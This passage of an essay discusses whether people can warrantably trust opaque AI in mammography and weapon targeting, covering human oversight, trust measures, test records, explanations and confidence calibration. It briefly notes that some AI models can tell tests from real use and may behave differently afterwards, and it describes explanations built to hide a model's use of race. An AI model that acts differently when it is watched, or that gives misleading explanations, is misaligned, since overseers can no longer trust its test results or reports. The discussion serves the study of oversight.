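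Even if every step of the argument holds, some other arrangement might meet the duties without requiring anyone to trust a machine. The obvious candidates are requiring a person to approve every output, certifying the machine to act alone, banning it, leaving the task to people, and making the machine transparent.

### Requiring a person to approve every output

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why approval may fail. In industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, she wrote, designers had automated work because they thought human operators were unreliable. Yet they left those operators with the tasks the designers did not know how to automate, including noticing when the automation went wrong.

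People are bad at this task. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring the operator to click "approve" probably doesn't help either. Skills also fade without practice, so a radiologist who has spent five years confirming marks may no longer read images well enough to catch a bad one. Bainbridge reports a worry that the operators of her day were "riding on" skills they had learned while controlling plants by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

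Bainbridge's deepest objection is that a person asked to check a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". The computer can weigh more factors than he can, and faster, so he cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. He can only ask whether the result looks acceptable. But if managers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the job, he has no good standard for what is acceptable.

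That claim is too strong for some cases. People in vigilance experiments miss more signals as time passes, but they still catch many. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. No officer could search a thousand hours of video for a rocket launcher, but he may be able to tell in a minute whether one clear frame shows a launcher or a farm truck. Approval is a real safeguard when checking is that easy and he has time to do it. It is a much weaker safeguard for a faint shadow on a mammogram, or for a launcher that the software never flagged.

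Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes things worse, because it helps governments justify using faulty systems and lets them blame the operator when something goes wrong. Sometimes people can't oversee an algorithm properly because of their workload. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him on overseers who have a tight schedule and "many cases to review".

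Green discusses government decisions about citizens, and a radiologist with years of training may be a better overseer than a caseworker handed a risk score. But his worry could still apply to the officer in the invented district with the rocket launchers, where four in five proposals were wrong. If the officer received sixty such proposals in an hour and spotted half of the errors, he would still approve strikes on 24 ordinary trucks. He would be relying on the software for those strikes as much as if nobody had asked for his approval, but they would be recorded as human decisions.

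### Letting the machine act alone

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that in many experiments the AI is more accurate than the participants, who could improve their results by always following its advice. Law and ethics aside, it is then unclear why a person should be involved.

There is fairly strong evidence that people working with AI do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found an average shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them helped when the people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to that study, found a similar result with newer systems. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations,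 but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of whichever was better. In health care, Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 studies and found that teams beat both the clinician and the AI less often than expected, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*.

These averages cover results that vary enormously, so a particular clinic can learn little from them about its own radiologists. The benchmark is also demanding because it is whichever of the two proved better in each experiment, which a clinic has to know in advance.

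The case for full automation is strongest when the task is narrow, conditions are stable, the machine alone has outperformed the team in a realistic trial, and somebody can measure its errors afterwards. Under these conditions, a doctor who keeps overruling correct outputs is harming patients, even if doing so feels responsible. The need for speed can also justify full automation. Bainbridge held that if a failure develops within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary "whatever the investment needed". She thought nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

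It is not always clear what "better alone" means, though. In the invented screening programme, the software flags 54 women with cancer and 994 without. Suppose the radiologist reviews these and dismisses 800 of the false alarms, but also three of the cancers. The software alone finds three more cancers, while the pair spares 800 women further tests and weeks of worry. To say which does better, someone has to decide how to weigh the missed cancers against the avoided false alarms.

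A weaker partner can also be useful if it makes different mistakes. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* combined separate predictions by people and image-classifying programs. A person paired with a program could do better than a combination of programs, even when each program was more accurate than the person. But this depends on the person giving her own answer rather than approving the machine's.

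People still have to trust a machine that is certified to act alone. A clinic that files images unread when its software finds nothing abnormal relies on that software far more than a clinic whose radiologist looks at every image. The regulator, the developer and the clinic's managers have to decide whether that reliance is justified, and the radiologist may have no part in the decision.

### Banning it, or keeping the task human

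A ban is right for a system that nobody can control well enough to use lawfully, and Wood's exclusion of egregiously unpredictable weapons already amounts to one. Green would also accept bans on uses that cross a moral red line, however accurate the algorithm is. Any other ban means losing the system's benefits. If the mammogram software finds tumours that radiologists miss, for example, some women will die because the clinic isn't allowed to use it.

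For the remaining tasks, Green suggests asking how much discretion each one needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The answers determine whether a task goes to people, to the algorithm or to both. Judging proportionality is a strong candidate for people alone. But it is difficult to keep one task human when machines do the work around it. An officer can weigh the harm to civilians by himself and still depend on software to select which buildings he sees. Modern armies gather so much video that he can hardly avoid depending on it.

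### Making the system transparent

Transparency would let people check a system's reasoning instead of taking its results on trust. This is a good reason to use a simple model where engineers can build one that performs as well as the opaque one.

Transparency doesn't save time, however. Bainbridge noted that if an operator must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if another way would be technically better. A gun that waited for its crew to follow each calculation would be useless against missiles. Wood makes a similar point about reading explanations in the field. He also thinks that people have never needed transparency in order to trust. Green cites evidence that showing people how a model works can make them worse at spotting its errors.

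### What the argument leaves open

None of the five alternatives works for every task, and most still leave somebody depending on outputs that nobody has checked. The argument therefore establishes a need for warranted reliance, meaning reliance backed by good evidence about the system. It is less clear that this reliance has to be trust. *Before and beyond trust* (Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2021) argues that efforts to win public trust in medical AI can be dangerous, because they leave the people who trust exposed and distract from the work that would make the trust deserved. The paper favors building the conditions for reliance instead.

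This disagreement is partly about what "trust" means. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* summarises an account by Ferrario and colleagues, in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while monitoring it less. If trust means only that, anyone who sensibly depends on an algorithm's unchecked outputs trusts it, and Wood's conclusion follows quite easily.

Wood also argues that the people in charge of an opaque system should see it as a teammate, whether or not it is really an agent, because treating something so unpredictable like a hammer would be risky and perhaps negligent. Konaev and colleagues, writing for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, report that the US military similarly wants "trusted partners", partly to limit the risks of unchecked machine autonomy. But people handle explosives and strong medicines with great care without thinking of them as teammates.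 Experiments are needed to show whether seeing a machine as a teammate makes soldiers more careful or just fonder of it.

The steps also don't show that the individual operator should decide how far to trust. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022) cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who denies that anyone needs to trust AI at all, since engineers can build it so that we can hold people to account for its failures. Balis and O'Neill think trust is essential, but consider trust in the surrounding military organisation the hardest part and arguably the most important. Institutions seem to matter to clinicians too, several of whom said in interviews for *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* that they would find a model more trustworthy if a respected institution endorsed it.

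Institutions are better placed than operators to judge how far a system should be trusted in general, since a regulator with records from a hundred clinics can spot failings that a single radiologist cannot. But no regulator will see that this morning's images are blurred, or hear a patrol report a farm truck where the software has identified a launcher. The operator has to judge whether the tests covered today's case, and can do that only if the testers have explained what they covered.

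## What does trust in an opaque system consist of?

A radiologist who says she trusts a colleague may mean that he rarely misses a tumour, or that he would admit it if he did. It is not obvious that both meanings apply to software. Psychologists have studied what people mean when they say they trust a machine, and philosophers disagree about how much trust a machine could deserve.

### Four facets in two groups

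Wood takes his account of trust from a questionnaire by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who explain how they built it in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023). They collected 62 words and phrases related to trustworthiness, such as "skilled" and "honest", and asked people to place each one on a scale from capacity trust (trust that an agent can complete a task) to personal trust (trust that it will not put you at risk). They expected to find these two kinds of trust, but four facets fitted the answers better: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical.

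In a second study, people sorted 32 trust words and five unrelated ones into bins for those four facets, with an extra bin for words that fit none of them. They put most words where the first study's results predicted. Between 51 and 88 per cent of people agreed on where to put the top words in each bin.

The first version of the questionnaire has these sixteen items, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024):

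| Kind of trust | Facet | Items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent |
| Performance | Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous |
| Moral | Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity |

People can answer "Does Not Fit" to any item, and do this more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items. Malle and Ullman suggest that respondents may find it absurd to rate "the ethical integrity of a convolutional net", the kind of network typically used to read mammograms.

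The two larger groups appeared in an online experiment. Ullman and Malle, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, analysed answers from 759 people who read about a robot with a job, such as choosing suspicious airport passengers to search. They rated the robot, read that its behaviour had changed, and rated it again. In one version, the robot went from completing its task 7 times out of 10 to completing it all 10 times, or only 4. In another, it went from following most of the airport's procedures to following all of them, or disregarding them.

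In Ullman and Malle's study of trust in a robot, ratings of how reliable and how capable it was rose and fell together, as did ratings of how ethical and how sincere it was. The four individual qualities were harder to separate than these two pairs. News about one quality also affected ratings of others, and news about the robot's sincerity barely changed any rating. Ullman and Malle claim only partial support for the idea that trust has several dimensions. If soldiers respond in the same way, they may rate a weapon that breaks down less often as somewhat more ethical too, even if nobody has checked whether it is.

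Ullman later asked 92 people to sort 41 trust words into groups of their own. Their groups suggested a fifth facet, benevolence, which the second version of the questionnaire includes. But when people rate an actual robot or person, their answers still usually form only two groups.

Some evidence comes from real encounters in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), where people's moral trust in a small robot fell significantly after a staged breach of trust, but their performance trust did not. This evidence is weak because technical problems left only 14 of the 24 participants to analyze, and performance trust may have changed too little to detect in so few people. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that the questionnaire was validated using written descriptions of robots, so it may not work reliably when people deal with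 real ones.

The questionnaire is good evidence that people distinguish performance from morals when they talk about trust. But it measures how trustworthy they think a machine is, and they may be wrong.

### A weapon that holds its fire

Wood uses the facets to argue against giving a system a single trust score. He compares two weapons. One finds and hits enemy vehicles dependably but doesn't account for nearby civilians. The other strikes less reliably because its designers built in safeguards that hold it back when civilians are close. He thinks asking which is more trustworthy is a mistake, because it reduces several qualities to one scale.

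Suppose each weapon encounters 100 enemy vehicles, 20 of them so close to civilians that a strike would be unlawful. The first weapon hits 95 vehicles, including 19 of those 20. The second hits 76, all of them lawfully. An army that counted only hits would prefer the first weapon. It would also rate the second weapon equal to a third that tries to strike every vehicle but jams 24 times in 100. The third weapon would also hit 76 vehicles, but about 15 of those strikes would be unlawful.

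One could object that this army is counting the wrong thing. The first two weapons each hit 76 of the 80 lawful targets, so the second is no less reliable at the job the army should have set. If we count correct decisions, including decisions not to fire, the first weapon gets 77 out of 100 and the second gets 96. Ethics would then be part of performance, and a single score might be enough after all.

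Counting correct decisions works only if someone can say for each test which strikes would have been lawful. That is easy when a vehicle is parked in an empty field, but much harder when the answer depends on how much the target matters to a commander's plan. The count also treats all errors alike. The second weapon's four errors are missed vehicles, which may lead to soldiers' deaths, while 19 of the first weapon's 23 errors are unlawful strikes. An army choosing between them should look at each kind of error separately.

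### Does trust need transparency?

Wood's broader claim is that "trust does not require transparency". People could judge a system on three of the four facets without knowing how it works inside. If an army tests an opaque targeting system in many conditions and it always works as intended, the army has reason to call it capable, and each further success is a reason to call it reliable. If the system also holds back whenever a target is unclear or many civilians are at risk, Wood thinks people could reasonably call it ethical, although he admits the word is awkward for a machine.

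Wood concedes that it is unclear how an AI could have the fourth facet, sincerity, since people may see any sign of it as mere programming. The second version of the questionnaire renames this facet "transparent". *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists that word alongside "genuine", "sincere" and "candid", so it means being open with people rather than having workings they can inspect.

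Wood also points out that people are opaque. An officer can trust his sergeant in every sense on the questionnaire without knowing how her brain produces her decisions.

Much of science is opaque too. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, call a process opaque to a person who cannot access and check every step that justifies its result. A large computer simulation is opaque even to the scientists who wrote it, because it has too many steps for anyone to check. If trust required transparency, they could not trust their own results. Using a second program to describe how the first one works does not necessarily help. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, note that the second program may be faulty or biased, so people would need a reason to trust it too.

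These are good reasons to think that trust does not require transparency. But the comparison with people supports Wood's argument less than it seems to, because the officer has other grounds for trusting his sergeant that he lacks for trusting a machine.

The officer shares many of the sergeant's motives. She wants to get home alive, and she would probably be horrified to kill a child, so he can guess how she will act in situations where he has never seen her. He can also question her. If she says that a vehicle is a launcher because she saw a rail on its roof, he can look for the rail himself. People's accounts of their own reasoning are often wrong, but they can still give him something to check. *Not someone, but something* (Beger, 2025), an opinion paper on medical AI, makes a similar point about clinicians, whose reasoning patients can challenge and who must answer for their decisions.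 The sergeant also knows that a court martial can punish her if she shoots recklessly, which gives her a reason to be careful even if the officer has misjudged her character.

Human abilities also tend to come in familiar combinations. A medical student who passes a hard examination can almost certainly tell a photograph of a chest from one of a knee. Software that passes the same examination may not be able to, so its pass is weaker evidence of what else it can do.

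Even with people, trust often depends on someone else having checked. Durán and Pozzi mention a woman who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without medical qualifications. Her patients probably trusted her because they assumed she had been to medical school.

None of this makes the sergeant transparent, so Wood's claim still holds. But it does mean a machine's users need some substitute for shared motives, the ability to ask questions and the threat of punishment. Wood suggests familiarity, like a handler's with a dog. Others suggest relying on the machine's record.

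### What a clean record proves

Durán and Formanek defend computational reliabilism, the view that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable machine makes you a good espresso today, you have reason to expect another tomorrow, even if you don't know how the machine works. A good cup from an unreliable machine may just have been luck. Durán has since extended the view from simulations to algorithms in general, and London's comparison of opaque software with aspirin supports the same approach to medical AI.

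Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation: engineers check that the program correctly carries out the underlying mathematics, and compare its results with the world.
- Robustness: researchers check whether differently built models give the same answer. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population affected.
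- History: the methods behind the program have a record of successes and failures.
- Expert knowledge: specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether the results are plausible. The authors consider this rather weak on its own.

These apply fairly well to the mammogram program. A clinic could compare the program's marks with biopsies and later diagnoses, or with the marks of another company's program. Agreement between the two programs would be less reassuring if both companies had trained them on the same images, because the programs might then miss the same tumours.

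People can easily overestimate what a record proves. If a targeting system has a true failure rate of p, the probability that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n.

With 300 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent. A system that failed in 1 per cent of uses would pass all 300 tests about 5 per cent of the time, and one that failed in 0.5 per cent of uses would pass them about 22 per cent of the time. The army would need 30,000 clean tests to lower the bound to one failure in 10,000 uses.

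The bound is even less reassuring for Wood's ethical facet. Perhaps only 10 of the 300 tests had civilians near the target, and the system held its fire in all 10. The 3/n approximation is poor for so few tests, but the exact bound is still about 26 per cent. The army therefore could not rule out that the system fires in a quarter of such cases.

All this assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the system's actual use. Three hundred clips of the same truck on the same afternoon are closer to one test than to 300. Durán and Formanek likewise claim only that a process reliable in one situation will very probably be reliable in a similar one. But someone has to decide what counts as similar, for example whether a program's record on all mammograms is enough to judge how reliable it is on an image of dense breast tissue. Some recent AI models can also distinguish tests from real use,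 so their behaviour in tests may not show how they will behave afterwards.

When a program with a good record misses a cancer, it may still count as reliable overall, so it is unclear what a radiologist should conclude. Durán and Pozzi raise this as a problem for reliabilism. One failure in 300 tests raises the upper bound on the program's failure rate from 1 to about 1.6 per cent, which by itself is hardly a reason to abandon it. It matters more whether the miss was a one-off or the first sign that the program fails on a certain kind of image. Somebody has to investigate the case to find out, because the number of failures is not enough to tell.

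A record also can't show that a use is acceptable. Durán and Pozzi discuss a network that could reportedly pick out criminals from photographs of faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. Even if that figure were right, a judge who imprisoned someone because of the shape of their nose would violate that person's right to a fair trial.

### Knowing what a weapon values

In *Trust but Verify* (2018), Heather Roff and David Danks distinguish trust based on predictability, which suits ordinary artefacts, from a deeper trust based on knowing someone's values, beliefs and dispositions. They argue that a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of a battlefield, so soldiers could not rely on its record alone and would need the deeper kind of trust.

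Knowing someone's values helps predict how they will act in new situations. An officer who knows that his sergeant puts civilians first can expect her to hold her fire when a school bus stops beside a launcher, even if he has never seen her in that situation. If he could know the same about a weapon, he would depend much less on whether its tests had included school buses.

An opaque weapon's values are hard to discover. Its designers can say what they intended, but the officer mostly has to infer the rest from its past behaviour, so he still relies on its record. Inferring values lets him predict more than the record alone would, but it also gives him more ways to be wrong. A weapon that held its fire near civilians in every test might have been responding to their bright clothes, and it could then fire on civilians in dark coats.

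The division drawn in *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 papers on autonomous weapons, seems too simple. In its account, people who see the weapons as mere tools need them only to be reliable and predictable, while people who see them as moral agents set a higher threshold for trust. But an officer who doesn't think a weapon is a moral agent still has good reason to ask how it ranks civilian lives against hitting its target, because that ranking can be a fact about how the software behaves.

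### Betrayal and disappointment

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting machines. They usually start from the distinction Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) between trust, which can be betrayed, and mere reliance, which cannot. Immanuel Kant, for example, took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could set their clocks by him. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were only relying on his habits.

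Durán and Pozzi describe how Mark Ryan and Joshua Hatherley applied this to AI in 2020. Ryan considers three accounts of trust. The affective account requires the trusted party to act out of goodwill towards the person who trusts them. The normative account requires that they ought to do what they are trusted to do, and that others can blame them if they don't. Software has no goodwill, and it makes little sense to blame it, so it meets neither requirement. The rational account requires only a judgement that the other party will probably perform as expected. Software can satisfy that, but Ryan thinks this is just reliance. Hatherley similarly distinguishes predicting that someone will do something from judging that they ought to, and concludes that the pursuit of trustworthy AI is a conceptual misunderstanding.

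In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues instead that to trust something is to stop asking whether it will do what we depend on it to do. A climber trusts her rope in this sense when she puts her weight on it without wondering whether it will hold. He thinks we can feel betrayed by objects too, because we have let them become part of how we think and act.

Nguyen's account fits the radiologist well. After a few months with the software, she may stop asking whether an image marked clear is clear. The account also explains why trust is useful, since nobody can get through eighty images while questioning everything, and dangerous, since she may stop questioning the software on the images where it is weak. An important part of trusting it well is therefore being able to start asking again, for example after the clinic buys a new scanner.

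Whether to call her attitude trust or reliance is partly a matter of words, because she needs the same evidence before she acts on a mark either way. The distinction matters more after a failure. If the software misses a tumour because of a fault that its developer knew about and hid, she could reasonably feel betrayed by the developer rather than by the software.

### Trusting the people behind the machine

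One view is that trust in AI is really trust in people. According to Durán and Pozzi, Margit Sutrop holds that we trust a system's designers and developers instead of the system. On Philip Nickel's account, we trust an AI by giving it discretion over some matter, but its designers bear the obligations that come with our trust. Beger reports an argument for trusting the larger system of people, rules and institutions around the AI.

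Moral trust is much easier to understand when it is placed in these people. A developer can be sincere about a program's failures, and the people who run a hospital can care whether its patients live. Courts can punish the developer or the hospital, and the radiologist can at least try to question them. These relationships offer some of what the officer had with his sergeant but not with the machine.

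The people who assess a medical program don't all deserve the same trust. A developer knows the program best but also profits from selling it, and the developer of the sepsis program discussed earlier reported much better results than an outside team found. An independent tester has less reason to exaggerate how well the program works but may not have access to the hospital's own scanner. The hospital can measure how the program does on its own patients, but its managers may have bought it to save money. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that the people responsible for a computational system must assess whether it is trustworthy rather than assume its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. The paper says the same of the public, but a patient has no practical way to do this and has to depend on others.

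Durán and Formanek's account has the same dependence. They require evidence that the methods used to show a system is reliable are themselves reliable, and they admit they cannot say where this chain of evidence ends. In practice it often ends with an institution that is as opaque to the radiologist as the software is. She has probably never met anyone from the regulator or read the full test report. Beger warns that when responsibility is spread across developers, regulators, hospitals and users, it may be unclear who is in charge.

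Trust in institutions cannot fully replace trust in the machine, because none of them sees the image in front of the radiologist. They can at least tell her when the machine changes. If the developer updates the software overnight, 300 error-free tests of the old version may be weak evidence of how well the new one works.

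## Do explanations and stated confidence help people trust correctly?

A test record shows the radiologist how the software performs on thousands of mammograms, but she has to decide about one. To help her, developers offer explanations, which should show why the software marked this image as suspect, and confidence figures, which should show how likely the mark is to be right. If both worked well, she could follow the software when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

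### Explaining an opaque model or building a clear one

Most explanations of image software are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them and the model itself stays opaque. A common kind is a heat map, which colours the parts of the mammogram that most influenced the mark. If the software also uses the woman's medical records, the explanation may be a list of weighted features, such as "age 62: +0.3, earlier biopsy: +0.2".

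An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because its designers restricted its form so that people can follow it. For example, a hypothetical model for mammograms might give two points for a lump with a ragged edge and one for a cluster of calcium specks, and flag any image with two points or more. A radiologist could redo the sum and, if the model had counted a fold of skin as a ragged edge, see where it went wrong.

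Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for using interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She points out that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it reproduced everything the original model computed, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

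Heat maps also don't show how the network used the part of the image they highlight. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the heat maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" are almost the same. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over a shadow on a mammogram can't tell from the patch whether the network responded to the shadow's shape or to a scratch across it.

Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models are more accurate than interpretable ones, at least for data that come as tables with meaningful columns. Defenders of opaque models usually argue that giving them up would lead to deaths because the replacements would be less accurate. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed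 problems in the data that they could correct. She also reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as well as a program that American courts use, which needs more than 130 facts about a person.

She accepts that deep networks perform much better on images, though she thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. Her argument is therefore stronger for a sepsis alarm than for mammograms or drone video.

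Rudin has also proposed that nobody use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that opaque models would rarely, if ever, pass this test. It seems right to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the opaque model, but it is hard to prove that no such interpretable model exists. A regulator would probably have to settle for evidence of a serious attempt to build an interpretable model.

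### What people do with explanations

An explanation can match a model's predictions and still hide what a user most needs to know. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. The model used race and gender, which the law students they surveyed had said it should not use. They then generated three explanations that agreed with the model's predictions 97 to 99 per cent of the time. An explanation could agree this closely without mentioning race or gender, because other facts about the defendants correlated with both.

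Forty-one of the students saw either the model or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1 per cent of those who saw the model said yes, compared with 88 per cent of those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender and mentioned past jail terms and missed court dates. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is very large. Six other students could query the model through an interactive tool, and only one trusted it.

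A dishonest developer could use this method on purpose. But clinicians can also make mistakes when the explanation openly shows the fault. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested clinicians from 13 American states on written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 226 participants saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not.

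Jabbour and colleagues found that a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not undo the harm. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these explanations plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so a doctor who studied them had good reason to reject the prediction.

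Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI was more accurate than the people in many earlier experiments that had seemed to show explanations help. Anything that made people agree with the AI more would therefore have raised their scores. Bansal's team instead had people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school admission test, tasks at which people and AI were about equally good.

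In a study of 1,626 people, those who judged beer reviews without help were right 82 per cent of the time, and the AI alone was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent. Adding an explanation gave 88 per cent, which was not significantly different, and explanations brought no significant gain in the other two tasks. Overall, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. An experiment that includes only correct advice can't detect whether explanations make people accept wrong answers. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants never received a wrong diagnosis.

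People may not study explanations closely enough to spot a bad one. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. They asked 199 online participants to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions that were right three times in four.

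People choosing which ingredient to remove followed the AI's wrong suggestions 64 per cent of the time when the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The figure fell to 48 per cent with designs that made people choose before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. These three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that making people choose first works better than the other two.

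These designs didn't improve overall accuracy either. People found the right ingredient to remove in 57 per cent of all meals with them and 56 per cent with simple explanations, which suggests that they rejected some good advice along with the bad. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that best protected them from bad advice. Radiologists who had to record a verdict before seeing the software's might well copy fewer of its mistakes, but they would probably complain about the requirement.

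Later evidence on heat maps agrees with these results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone and 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests.

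Explanations in words may help more. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared physicians who had no help with those given a language model's diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The 23 physicians who saw the reasoning diagnosed most accurately.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI agents built on language models. Each team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with explanations and confidence figures, and then chose a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when the explanations cited specific clues in the question. This result is observational, so the agents that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. Still, it makes sense that explanations help most when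 they contain something people can quickly check. A doctor told that a scan shows "fluid at the base of the left lung" can look for it, but she has little to verify if the AI only marks the scan with a coloured patch.

### When is 90 per cent confidence worth believing?

A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right nine times in ten. A clinic can check this by grouping past images by the software's stated confidence and comparing each group's figure with the share the software marked correctly. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. The one that Bansal and colleagues used for reviews was, and they corrected its confidence figures using cases whose answers they knew. Such a correction works only while new cases resemble the ones used to make it.

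Calibration alone does not make a confidence figure useful. In the invented screening programme, 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, so software that gave every woman a 0.6 per cent chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the radiologist work out which women have it. Like a radiologist's trust, the figure can also be right on average but too high for dense tissue. If the software states 90 per cent confidence on 1,000 images and is right on 95 per cent of the 800 ordinary ones but only 70 per cent of the 200 dense ones, it is right on 900 overall and still counts as calibrated.

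With a well-calibrated figure, she can weigh the two possible errors. Suppose the clinic considers a missed cancer 49 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. If *p* is the probability of cancer, recalling the woman is better when 49*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 2 per cent. An officer who considers hitting a farm truck nine times as bad as letting a launcher escape would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that he was looking at a launcher. (He would still have to judge proportionality.)

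*A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) points out that for such a decision the confidence needs to be accurate only near the threshold. This clinic would act differently if the software confused 1 per cent with 3 per cent, but not if it confused 60 per cent with 80 per cent.

Confidence figures from different systems may not be comparable. One question in the trivia tournament asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. One agent answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence, and another gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87 per cent. Gor and colleagues found that following stated confidence gave the right answer only 52.3 per cent of the time. The teams seemed to sense this, since they cited confidence in just 2.2 per cent of their decisions to revise an answer. The agents used older models, such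 as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

### Letting the machine abstain

Designers can also let a system abstain, or answer "I don't know", when its confidence is too low. This works if most of the system's errors are in the cases it is unsure about. In each of Bansal and colleagues' two review tasks, the AI was wrong on 8 of 50 reviews, and 7 of those errors were among the 25 reviews it was less confident about. If it had abstained on those 25, it would have made only one error on the rest, but people would have had to judge the 25 without help.

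A clinic would face the same trade-off, and the images left for the radiologist would probably include many of the hardest. She might also look less carefully at the other images, and the few errors remaining there would come with high confidence.

Software doesn't reliably report low confidence when an image is unlike anything in its training data. It could give 95 per cent to blurred images from a new scanner because its developers never trained it on blur. Canal and colleagues describe a separate score for the likelihood that an input comes from a different source than the training data. They caution that this is hard to define without assumptions about how the new data differ. Those assumptions may be harder to make in war, where an officer might not know how the enemy has disguised its trucks, than in a clinic that knows it has bought a new scanner.

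### Language models that sound sure and agree too readily

How a language model words an answer can affect how much people trust it, even when the model states no confidence figure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of its answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though those answers were no more accurate.

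More cautious wording can help. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions. When an AI's answers included first-person expressions of doubt, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves. But if a model added such phrases to every answer, they wouldn't help users tell which answers to doubt.

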